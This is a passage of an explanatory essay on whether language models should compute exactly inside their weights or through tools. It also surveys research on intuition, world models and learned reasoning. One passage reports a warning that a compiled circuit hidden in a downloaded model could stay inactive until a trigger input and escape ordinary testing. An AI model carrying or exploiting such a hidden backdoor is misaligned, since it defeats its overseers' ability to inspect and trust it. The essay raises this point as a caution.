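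4. Another small trained network feeds the result into the tokens that follow. Learned gates control how much each token changes, and they can shut the result out when the text contains no sum.

Networks normally learn by tracing an error in the output back through every step. That doesn't work through this module's calculator, because the module picks the most probable digit, and a small change in the probabilities usually leaves that choice the same. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained the part that reads the sum separately, on questions labelled with the right numbers and operation. They also gave the part that writes the answer correct results from the start, so that it could learn before the reading part was reliable. They kept Llama's own weights fixed. Some other hybrid systems instead make the symbolic step itself differentiable, so that errors can be traced through it.

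On a standard test with numbers of up to five digits, the modified Llama got 99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications right, and 98% of divisions. A version with the same number of extra weights but no calculator got 95% of additions and 22% of multiplications right. Google's PaLM, which has 535 billion weights, got 91% of multiplications right with worked examples in the prompt and no special training.

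Dietz and Klakow also tried adding a trainable bypass around the calculator, but accuracy fell and varied more between runs. They suspect that the bypass quickly learned to make rough guesses, which then interfered with the exact results. If so, a network that has already learned to estimate may need to unlearn this before it can use an exact answer well.

The design handles only numbers up to a length fixed in advance and does one calculation per question. Dietz and Klakow tested it on simple question templates, not word problems. It is doubtful whether the network itself computes anything, because the multiplication is conventional code. The module connects the network more directly to a calculator but does not teach it to multiply.

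### Percepta's computer

Percepta's design meets this objection, because the transformer's weights themselves carry out the instructions. The network has seven layers and keeps 36 numbers for each token. It runs WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which other software can translate programs written in C. To add 3 and 5, it reads a program of four instructions and writes a record of each step:

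1. "Constant 3" puts 3 on the stack, a pile of numbers that the program is working on.
2. "Constant 5" puts 5 on top of it.
3. "Add" takes both numbers off and puts 8 in their place.
4. "Output" returns 8, and the program halts.

An ordinary computer overwrites its memory, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of a text. It therefore has to work out the machine's current state from the record so far. To find the height of the stack, an attention head averages the effects of all earlier steps, weighting them equally. After the addition, the effects are +1, +1 and −1, with an average of ⅓. Multiplying by the number of steps, 3, gives a height of 1. The network keeps its place in the program in the same way.

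Finding a stored value takes a different calculation. In attention, each earlier token has a key, the current token has a query, and a score shows how well they match. Percepta gives each attention head only two numbers for its keys and two for its queries. A value stored at memory address *j* has the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a search for address *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). The score is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second:

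2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

The squared difference is zero only when *j* = *i*, so the right address always scores highest. For *i* = 3, the scores at addresses 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. A copy of the article on a code-hosting site prints the key as (2*j*, *j*²), without the minus sign. That can't be right, because the scores would then be 16, 27 and 40, and the highest address would always score highest. If the program has written to address 3 several times, those entries tie, so the lookup also needs a way to favour the latest one, such as a tiny bonus for later steps.

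Using two numbers per key also makes the search fast. A standard transformer compares the query with every earlier token, so the millionth step takes about a million comparisons. Percepta's scores rise to one peak and then fall, so a search can repeatedly discard most of the remaining candidates and needs about 20 steps to search a million. Tzamos reports that the system generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and correctly solved a famously hard Sudoku by Arto Inkala in under three minutes.

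Percepta published its article without code or weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild of the basic design, made from the article alone by an AI system under a software architect's direction. The rebuilt network has 12 kinds of instruction, and its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. This confirms the principle at a small scale, but not Percepta's speed or full instruction set.

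When the rebuilders tried to train a network to do the same job, it learned to fetch the right numbers from the stack but could not reliably add them. At best it ran 39 of 50 programs perfectly. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports a better result with a standard transformer trained on step-by-step records of randomly generated programs in a small language called MicroPy. The transformer then ran human-written programs it had not seen in training, with every token correct. So training can produce an exact interpreter, provided it uses exact execution records and the programs fit within a fixed length.

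Percepta's computer isn't a large language model, despite the article's title. Its seven layers can run a Sudoku solver but can't write one or hold a conversation. Tzamos suggests pairing it with a slower general model that plans the computation. One network would then write a program and the other would run it, which is close to how a tool call divides the work.

### Arithmetic circuits in a finished model

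Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, put exact arithmetic into two language models that already existed, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah calculated the new weights directly, with no training examples. In Granite the process is as follows:

1. Sah lengthens the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token from 2,560 to 3,700. The original weights ignore the new places, and the new weights ignore the old ones. Each layer also rescales the whole list by its average size, so Sah multiplies the original part by √(2560/3700), about 0.83, to cancel the effect of the extra length.
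2. The circuit checks whether the text has reached the end of a sum it supports, such as "348 * 29 =". If it hasn't, the circuit contributes exactly zero.
3. Attention heads bring the digits of both numbers to the equals sign.
4. Later layers multiply the digits, add up the columns and handle the carries, as in long multiplication.
5. The circuit greatly raises the probability of the correct answer tokens, one after another, then switches off and leaves the rest of the sentence to the original network.

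The rescaling in each layer causes the main difficulty. It multiplies every number in the circuit by an unknown factor λ, which can vary more than 250-fold. Sah stores a reference value *r* beside each number *x*. Both pick up the same factor, so their ratio is still *x*/*r*. The layers have no division operation, so Sah uses the following identity, in which SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU:

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−*e*ᵘ*r*)(−*e*ᵘ*x*) d*u* = *x*/*r*

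The integral runs over all values of *u*. Multiplying both *r* and *x* by λ is the same as adding ln λ to *u*, which shifts the curve sideways without changing the area under it. The circuit approximates the integral with a few dozen units at evenly spaced values of *u*.

The approximation has to be accurate enough to get every carry right. A column total of 19 carries 1 and a total of 20 carries 2, so an error of half a unit can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 for column totals up to 81. Models usually run in a less precise 16-bit format, where this bound isn't guaranteed. Granite got about 1% of its products wrong for this reason, including −348 × 29, which came out as −9,082 instead of −10,092.

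| 1,200 sums with numbers of up to six digits | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Model with the compiled circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Model with a router that sends the sum to Python | 100% | not reported |

The first row shows that small models were still bad at arithmetic in late 2026. After ordinary training on 12,800 examples, Granite got only 42.2% and Qwen 61.7% on a separate set of sums, where the circuits got 96.7% and 99.7%. The best result came from the plain Python router, which spots sums by pattern matching and needs no change to the model.

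The circuits also have a narrow range. The main version multiplies two numbers only if they have at most seven digits in total, so the network would have to estimate 4,817 × 2,936 itself. This version also ignores decimals, brackets, chains of operations and numbers with commas. However, it did not activate on any of the 10,400 test passages that contained no supported calculation.

Exact results still have to pass through the network's pattern recognition. Granite normally reads and writes numbers in groups of up to three digits, but Sah's first circuit wrote answers one digit at a time. With that circuit, Granite's score on 60 school word problems fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, the circuit's arithmetic was perfect and Granite misread the result. For example, Granite turned 64 into 6.4, and it followed a correct 5 × 250 = 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong". Unmodified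 Granite made the same kind of mistake when Sah fed it answers split into single digits. Once the circuit wrote digits in Granite's usual groups, the score rose to 42.

Errors can also occur when the model returns to normal generation. In one test of 1,200 sums, all seven of Qwen's errors came just after the circuit had finished. For 10 + −8, the circuit wrote the correct answer, 2, and the language model then appended a 0. Tool calls have the same weakness, because the network still has to use the result correctly.

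### What in-weight execution gains and loses

Speed is the most common argument for running computation inside the network. A tool call interrupts generation, and Dietz and Klakow point to the overhead of moving data between the graphics chip and the main processor. Avoiding this could plausibly save time on a short sum, but their comparison with tools lists features and includes no timings. For long computations, tools are faster. Percepta's computer needs up to five tokens per instruction, so at 30,000 tokens a second it may execute as few as 6,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor executes billions.

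More ambitious designs need far more computation or memory. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, describe QwenPU, a complete processor that its makers compiled into extra layers of Qwen 3.5 4B. It can run a tiny story-writing model, but the large model has to generate about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman reduced this to one token per character by designing a story generator that the added layers could evaluate directly. However, their generator predicted text less well than the tiny model, and their combined model takes up 18.1 GB, even though its language model has only 0.8 billion weights.

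Sah's circuits use far fewer resources, but they run for every token, whether or not the text contains a sum. They increased Granite's memory use from 6.8 to 7.9 GiB and Qwen's from 7.9 to 10.7 GiB. Processing a 2,048-token prompt took 36% longer with Granite and 49% longer with Qwen. A Python interpreter uses almost no resources until a model calls it.

In 50 tests, Sah's in-weight circuits supplied a result in mid-sentence and the text continued normally 98% of the time with Granite and every time with Qwen. A server that handles many conversations at once doesn't have to pause any of them to wait for a tool. The circuit also runs whenever it detects a sum, so the network doesn't have to call it. It can also run where security rules forbid models from executing code, which may be its best practical use.

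Tzamos sees another advantage in transparency, because a tool returns only an answer, whereas Percepta's network writes out every step. But a programmer can make a Python program print its steps too, and neither the gated calculator nor Sah's circuits write out any. Fast execution in a single pass conflicts with keeping a full written record. Sah also warns about hidden circuits in downloaded models. A circuit that stays at exactly zero until a particular input arrives won't show up in ordinary tests, and finding it would require inspecting the weights. A harness, by contrast, can log every tool call.

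Some people hope that models could learn by propagating errors back through a computation built into their weights. None of these constructions allows this yet. The gated calculator blocks the errors from passing back, and so does Percepta's memory lookup, because it selects only the best match. Tzamos suggests a softer lookup that blends the few best matches.

Moving a program into weights doesn't improve the program. In autumn 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small game-playing network without training it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, scored 514, 550 and 307. But when Goworek and colleagues asked models to write the same strategy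 as a Python program, every model's programs outscored its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol's program scored 301 and its network about 15.

The networks were programs in another form. Two models independently translated one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. On handwritten digits, where no short list of rules works well, the networks whose weights Astra wrote by hand averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and a trained network of the same size got 97%. The compiled weights also did worse than code on tasks where rules suffice.

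The most important test is whether exact arithmetic inside a model improves its reasoning, as Tzamos's argument implies. With Sah's circuits, Granite's score on a standard set of 1,319 school word problems rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%, and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. Word problems mostly use small numbers, which models already handle fairly well, so the gain could not have been very large. Still, the models set up the problems only about as well as before.

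Supporters can reply that Sah added the circuits too late. Dietz and Klakow argue that a model learns to guess sums during its original training because it has no way to get the true result. If the calculator were there from the beginning, the rest of the network could learn to present numbers clearly and build on exact answers. They left testing this for future work, and Percepta hasn't trained a large model with its two-number attention heads either. Training with exact computation from the start remains the most promising version of the view, but so far no results support it.

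### Whether the tool is part of the system

The aeroplane comparison assumes that an ability belongs to whichever part performs the task. Philosophers have long disputed that assumption for people. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. They see no reason to exclude a process that happens outside the head if it would count as thinking inside it.

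Clark and Chalmers don't count every object a person uses as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. He wrote the information there because he accepted it at the time. A language model with a calculator meets some of these conditions. If the harness always offers the calculator, it is constantly available and easy to use. Whether the model trusts it is less certain, since models may skip the tool for small sums, and Sato notes that a model's uncertainty about the next words can rise sharply just after a tool result arrives.

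On this view, the aeroplane comparison does not fit, because what matters is whether the model and its calculator, working together, can multiply. They can if the model calls the calculator reliably and accepts its results.

In "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a calculation, but the pencil doesn't think. They also propose that real cognition must involve meaning that doesn't depend on people's agreement. Thoughts have such meaning, but the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agreed on what letters stand for. A calculator's digits are like those marks, so by this test the calculator is a tool and not part of a mind.

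Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks on its own, and that a single neuron doesn't think either but can be part of a system that does. The dispute then depends on whether thinking requires some special ingredient, such as meaning that doesn't come from convention, or only that the parts work together in the right way.

Neither position does much to support in-weight execution. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, location matters less than reliable use, and Sah's first circuit failed on trust even though it was inside Granite's own weights. Adams and Aizawa's test doesn't help either, because Sah decided what every number in the circuit stands for, so its meaning is as conventional as that of a calculator's display. If the calculator is only a tool, so is the compiled circuit, even though it comes in the same file as the model.

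A learned ability might pass their test if a network's own states have meaning in the required sense, which philosophers also dispute. That gives people who want the network itself to compute a reason to prefer arithmetic learned in training to a circuit installed afterwards. For a bank that needs correct totals, the reliability of the whole system matters more. On the evidence so far, a model that does its arithmetic in Python is at least as accurate as one with a circuit inside, and costs less to run.

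## The view that language models lack intuition, not logic

Sah's circuits made Granite's arithmetic nearly exact but barely improved its performance on word problems, because working out which calculation to do is a separate skill. Some researchers think skills of this second kind are the real weakness of language models. They argue that the models already handle symbols well but lack the quick, wordless understanding that lets a person see how many blocks are in a pile and whether it is about to fall.

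### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018, left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds an alternative to language models. In Annelies Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, he says that language models succeed at coding and mathematics because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". A proof consists of symbols, so a system that rearranges them well is doing mathematics. In most everyday problems, however, words only describe the situation. Knowing which words tend to follow "the glass is near the edge of the table" is an indirect way of knowing what happens if someone bumps the table. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

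LeCun argues that training on text will never produce human-level AI, and he supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which makes roughly 115 terabytes of visual data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for text. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or at most 90 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. The child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through the eyes alone.

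The calculation shows that text is a small part of what people learn from, but it doesn't support everything LeCun concludes from it. Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth also acquire common sense, though they can learn from touch, hearing and movement. Leading models also no longer train on text alone, since many take images and some take video.

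LeCun argues that predicting video in detail is hopeless. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict. LeCun says he spent about ten years failing with this approach. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns a scene into an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, then predicts how that representation will change. A system with such a world model could simulate the results of different actions and choose the best one.

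LeCun doesn't think language models reason well outside mathematics and code, either. To him, reasoning means using a world model to search for a good sequence of actions, and a chain of thought is a very inefficient approximation of that search. So he thinks language models reason poorly because they lack a world model.

### Thought without language

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on people and animals. Mice have brains about a thousand times smaller than ours and no language, but they can work out how to move their bodies and handle objects in new situations. Human babies also understand much about their surroundings before they can speak. Tenenbaum argues that thinking starts with internal models of the world, and that language later extends them.

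Tenenbaum's second reason comes from brain research. Scans show that the brain's language system is distinct from the systems for other kinds of thinking. Even GPT-2, an OpenAI model that is small by today's standards, can predict how the language system responds to sentences. But models of this kind do much worse at tasks that combine language with logic, cause and effect, or an understanding of other people. He concludes that language models are good models of language, which is only one part of the mind.

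This would explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Its predecessor o1 had reached the level of the top 0.1% of students on the AIME but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. However, evidence about the brain doesn't settle what a machine can learn, because a network could acquire a model of the world from text and pictures even if people acquire theirs in another way.

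### The opposite diagnosis

Other researchers think that language models have intuition but lack logic. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, defines intuition as thinking that relies on similarity, experience and statistical patterns, without deliberate steps. This is close to how a language model works, and Sun cites experiments in which models resemble people. Both are more accurate at logic puzzles when the correct conclusion is also believable. In a test of predicting what a person with out-of-date information would believe, one model was right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Sun thinks the models lack explicit, rule-governed reasoning, so he would add the kind of reasoning that a logic program supplies.

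Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, tested this view with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions are designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected after 6 days. Half the city was infected on day 5, though many people say day 3. Five leading models averaged 86.8% on 50 questions of this type. Changing two of the three numbers lowered the average to 68.5%, changing all three lowered it to 53.1%, and replacing two with letters lowered it to 20.9%. With all three numbers changed, 94.9% of the errors came from wrong steps and 5.1% purely from arithmetic, so a calculator would have fixed very few of them.

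They then kept the wording similar but changed the principle. For example, a question about a virus that doubles daily became one about a virus that grows by the same amount each day, which is easier. The models averaged 12.5% on these questions, and about half of the errors repeated the solution to the original question. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long chain of thought, coped with new numbers but averaged only 10.0% when the principle changed. Ma and colleagues concluded that the models work like System 1. Their human comparison was weak because it used five people from their own laboratory, who each answered a fifth of the questions.

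These results are out of date, because all the models are from 2024 or earlier. A model that only matched questions to familiar ones would be unlikely to get every AIME problem right, since the contest has new problems each year. But GPT-5.2's result on the children's contest shows that a model can solve hard problems and still fail at easy ones.

### Four senses of intuition

Both diagnoses can seem true because the two sides mean different things by intuition, a word that covers at least four abilities. Someone looking at a tower of toy blocks uses perception to see which block rests on which. They may also use rough estimation to judge at a glance that there are about thirty blocks, and physical prediction to expect the tower to topple. The fourth ability is a feel for which step to try next, such as a mathematician's sense that a certain method will solve a problem. LeCun and Tenenbaum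 mostly mean physical prediction and the perception it depends on. Sun and Ma mean responding by similarity, which is how a model chooses a method.

In *BabyVision* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues collected 388 picture puzzles that need almost no knowledge or language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models, with 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. On counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, the adults got 100% and Gemini 20.5%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children of different ages, all from one school population. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

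Chen and colleagues blame the translation of pictures into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. More reasoning in words helped only a little. The largest Qwen vision model in the test scored 22.2% with a long chain of thought and 19.5% without one.

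Later models did far better, according to figures from two Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen team reports results with and without a code interpreter in its description of Qwen3.8 27B, and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, reports results with Python (Kimi, 2026).

| BabyVision | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.9% | not reported |
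| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | |

By the summer of 2026, the best model with Python scored within four points of adults. Some of the gain may come from practice on this type of puzzle. Chen and colleagues gathered 1,400 similar questions to study the effect of training, and developers could gather their own to train models. Even so, the claim that language models see worse than toddlers is out of date, at least for puzzles like these.

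Language models do better at rough estimation than critics expected. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) argued that they treat numbers as separate tokens with no sense of size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a linear formula could estimate a number's size from the internal values of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The formula predicted the number's logarithm, which measures how many doublings it takes to reach the number from 1. The prediction accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in simple prompts, for both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, but only 51% for numbers in real scientific papers.

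A network may therefore contain a quantity that it can't express. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pictures of 50 to 99 items, more than it had learned to count. The model never gave the right number, but got over 70% of yes-or-no comparisons between amounts right. The paper calls this a robust awareness of magnitude, which overstates the result, since guessing would get 50%. Comparisons that involve units are harder to interpret. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), models use separate rules of thumb for the number and for the unit.

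Human number sense also includes knowing when to avoid a calculation. A person multiplying 99 by 47 may subtract 47 from 4,700 to get 4,653. *SenseMath* (2026) tests whether models use such shortcuts, can tell when one applies, and can write new problems that allow one. It also cites earlier work in which reasoning models spent a lot of computation on trivial sums.

Tenenbaum's main evidence is a January 2025 study led by Luca Schulze Buschoff, which showed models pictures of stacked blocks and asked whether each stack was stable. The models could name the blocks' colours but struggled to match people's judgements about stability. The study measured agreement with people, who can be wrong about physics, and it predates the large gains on BabyVision.

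The cognitive scientists Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick had already built a program that does match people. It reconstructs the blocks in three dimensions from the picture and simulates the next few moments in an approximate physics engine, like those in video games. It needs no training to judge stability, and it can answer new questions almost as well, such as whether more red or more yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table.

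**A feel for the next step.** The rules of algebra allow a huge number of moves at each step of a proof, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. To solve a new competition problem, a model has to pick promising ones. LeCun's explanation of why models are good at mathematics leaves out this choice, since manipulating symbols correctly only helps if you know which manipulation to try. Success at mathematics is therefore evidence that the models have intuition in this fourth sense, as Sun's view predicts.

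This intuition can be unreliable. In Ma and colleagues' study, models quickly chose the wrong method because the question looked familiar. SenseMath also cites a 2025 study by Rahman and Mishra, in which models did well at problems with a fixed procedure but failed at the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The arithmetic is easy, but players can't look up the steps, so they rely on a sense of which combinations are worth trying. People who want machines to make scientific discoveries worry about the same ability. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, whose paper IT之家 compares with LeCun's views, argues that AI should simulate a physical situation and gain an intuition for it before deriving formulas or writing code.

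### What a tool can supply

If a model lacks perception or physical prediction, a calculator only adds logical ability that the model already has. Someone who can't see how many blocks are in a picture doesn't know what to type into a calculator. A model that misreads a word problem also can't give the calculator the right input, as the bakery example from PAL showed.

But the argument is much weaker against a code interpreter. On BabyVision, the same Qwen model gained about 20 points when it could run code. On ZeroBench, another set of visual puzzles, Python raised Claude Fable 5 from 23% to 46% and Kimi K3 from 23% to 41%. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, so a program can enlarge part of it, compare two shapes exactly or follow a line one pixel at a time. This turns some perception into computation. The model still has to work out what to measure and recognise when the program has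 measured the wrong thing.

A second neural network may help less than its strength in perception suggests, because a tool returns text. If a language model asks a vision model to describe a tangled line, the vision model has to put the line into words, which is the step that Chen and colleagues blame. Many language models also have a vision network built in, so a second one adds something only if it sees better or returns more exact information, such as the coordinates of each block. Drawing the answer instead of describing it hasn't helped so far either. Chen and colleagues asked image generators to mark their solutions on the pictures, and the best got 18.3%, with no mazes solved. They used a different set of questions and different scoring, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

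A physics simulator is a more promising tool. Tenenbaum and his colleagues had a language model translate descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for a simulation, then ran several simulations and averaged the results. Even with a small language model, the system predicted people's judgements about which blocks would fall almost as well as the earlier program that worked from pictures.

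This result complicates the usual match between System 1 and neural networks, because in Tenenbaum's system the explicit program supplies the physical intuition and the network supplies the language. He describes the industry's approach, in which the language model does the thinking and everything else is its tool, as "backward". He would put a model of the world at the centre and use language to build and extend it. In practice the two designs look alike, since in both a language model writes a program that other software runs. The main difference is that a typical tool call computes an answer, while Tenenbaum's programs describe a situation, including what is uncertain about it, and work out what is likely to happen.

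His team has also tried this on less physical problems. In one, the system judges how strong a paddler is from the results of several canoe races. The language model suggests which factors matter, such as strength and effort, and writes a small probabilistic program that connects them. If someone adds that a paddler slept badly, the model extends the program. The system's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model alone. Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary. In each area where such programs predict people's judgements very well, human scientists wrote at least part of the programs.

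LeCun's world models could also serve as tools. A language model would describe the situation and a possible action, and the world model would return the likely result. LeCun expects the reverse, with language as "an interface to a system that thinks". A planner may need to compare thousands of possible actions, and sending each one as a written request would be slow and lose detail.

### The reply from scaling

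Some researchers expect larger models and more training to close the gap without a new design. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown compared next-token prediction with evolution, where a simple rule applied on a huge scale produced complex organisms. He pointed to models that solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and to internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He sees no sign that progress is levelling off. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 30 percentage points in a year, and models are reaching top scores within months on tests that researchers had expected to stay hard for years.

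Success on olympiad problems is a weak reply to LeCun, who already grants that language models are good at mathematics. Perception is a better test, and size alone has done little to improve it. Among the Qwen models that Chen and colleagues compared, one with 4 billion weights scored 14.6%, one with 8 billion scored 13.1%, and one with 235 billion scored 22.2%. *KidVis* (2026), which compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on simple visual tasks, also found that models with more weights didn't consistently do better.

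Better training has raised scores much more. Qwen3.8 27B has about a ninth as many weights as the largest Qwen model in Chen's comparison and scores about three times as high without code. It also scores more than twice as high as Qwen3.6, which is the same size. It is still a language model with a vision network attached, so this progress didn't need the new architecture that LeCun calls for. LeCun could reply that these puzzles use still pictures, whereas his argument is about predicting what will happen next.

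## The view that one neural network can learn both

Alibaba's Qwen model became much better at visual puzzles through training, without any new kind of component. Several of the best-known AI researchers expect logical reasoning to improve the same way. They think a network that has learned intuition (System 1) can build on it to learn slow, rule-governed reasoning (System 2), without an attached logic program. Such a network may still use a calculator, as people do, but it should be able to reason without one.

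### Hinton and Sutton against hybrids

Geoffrey Hinton objected to hybrids in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He thinks the older, logic-based researchers naively assumed that because symbols go into a mind and come out of it, there must be symbols all the way through. Hinton thinks there are "big vectors of neural activity" in between, meaning long lists of numbers. He compared the builders of hybrids to a car company that admits electric motors work well and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine.

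Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) argue in *Deep Learning for AI* that lists of numbers have an advantage over symbols. In a logic program, "Tuesday" is a label that gets its meaning from its links to other labels. In a network, Tuesday and Thursday have similar lists of numbers, so most of what the network learns about one also applies to the other. They suggest that quick analogy of this kind is people's main way of reasoning and that logic developed much later. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton says symbolic AI started with deliberate reasoning, which is distinctly human, when it should have started with the perception and intuition that people share with animals. Once those work, he says, "reasoning comes next".

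The car comparison fits only some hybrids. Hinton was complaining about systems in which a symbolic program controls the network and uses it as a "low-level servant". When a language model calls a calculator, the network is in control. Gary Marcus also thinks Hinton skips the hard part. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he wants researchers to find out what allows a system to learn symbolic abstractions at all.

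In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, describes a pattern that recurs in several areas of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning. In 2025 he told Nature that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

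This is a strong argument against projects built from hand-written knowledge, like Cyc, but a weaker one against exact computation. The chess program that beat Kasparov was symbolic, since it applied the exact rules of chess to millions of positions. The best chess program today, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. A Python interpreter has no built-in theory of chess, speech or any other subject, and it gets more useful as computers get faster, so it's close to the general methods that Sutton recommends.

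### Bengio's plan for System 2

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, agreed that neural networks should learn to reason but doubted that making them larger would be enough. His slides for *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a 2019 NeurIPS lecture, label System 1 "current" deep learning and System 2 "future" deep learning. He wanted to keep some abilities of symbolic AI, such as handling variables and recombining small pieces of knowledge. One of his examples is a person who escapes from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. They have probably never seen this done, but they can work it out from what they know about headrests and windows. He did not want hand-written rules, because they can't learn from large amounts of data or deal with uncertainty.

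Bengio relied mainly on attention, which lets a network select a few items from many. If the network passes on the name of an item along with its value, later steps can refer to the item by name, much as a program refers to a variable. He also proposed giving the network a large "unconscious" state and a tiny "conscious" one that holds only a few items at a time. His reason was that people can often predict one thing from very few others. For example, they can predict that a dropped ball will fall without knowing the colour of the room.

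Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, describe the plan in terms of inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learning system prefer some solutions over others. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a network can't generalise without such assumptions. They contrast *E* = *mc*², which holds whatever else changes in the world, with "This year's GDP is 1.05 times last year's", which may fit a country's records perfectly and fail as soon as conditions change. They want networks to prefer rules of the first kind, which involve few variables and apply to many cases. They argue that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient" without additional biases.

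Sutton's essay counts against this plan too, since Bengio took his design from a theory of human consciousness, and Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think". Goyal and Bengio call an inductive bias a kind of training data in disguise, and they accept that its advantage may shrink when the real data is very large. Since then, language models have learned to reason mostly through more data, more computation and new training methods. But the transformer depends on attention, which Bengio had singled out. A chain of thought also resembles his small conscious state, because the network has to compress its work into one token at a time.

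### How a network learns to reason in steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. With a chain of thought it can do more, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. GPT-5.2, answering immediately, gave the wrong answer that 11000 contains an odd number of 1s. A model that writes out the steps doesn't need to count. It starts with "even", writes "odd" after the first 1 and "even" after the second, and repeats the last word after each 0. Each step depends on only one word and one digit, which makes it easy pattern recognition.

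Models first learned to write out steps from the worked solutions in their training text. Reinforcement learning then improves the steps. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each a reward *R*, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest version, each chain then changes the weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(chain)

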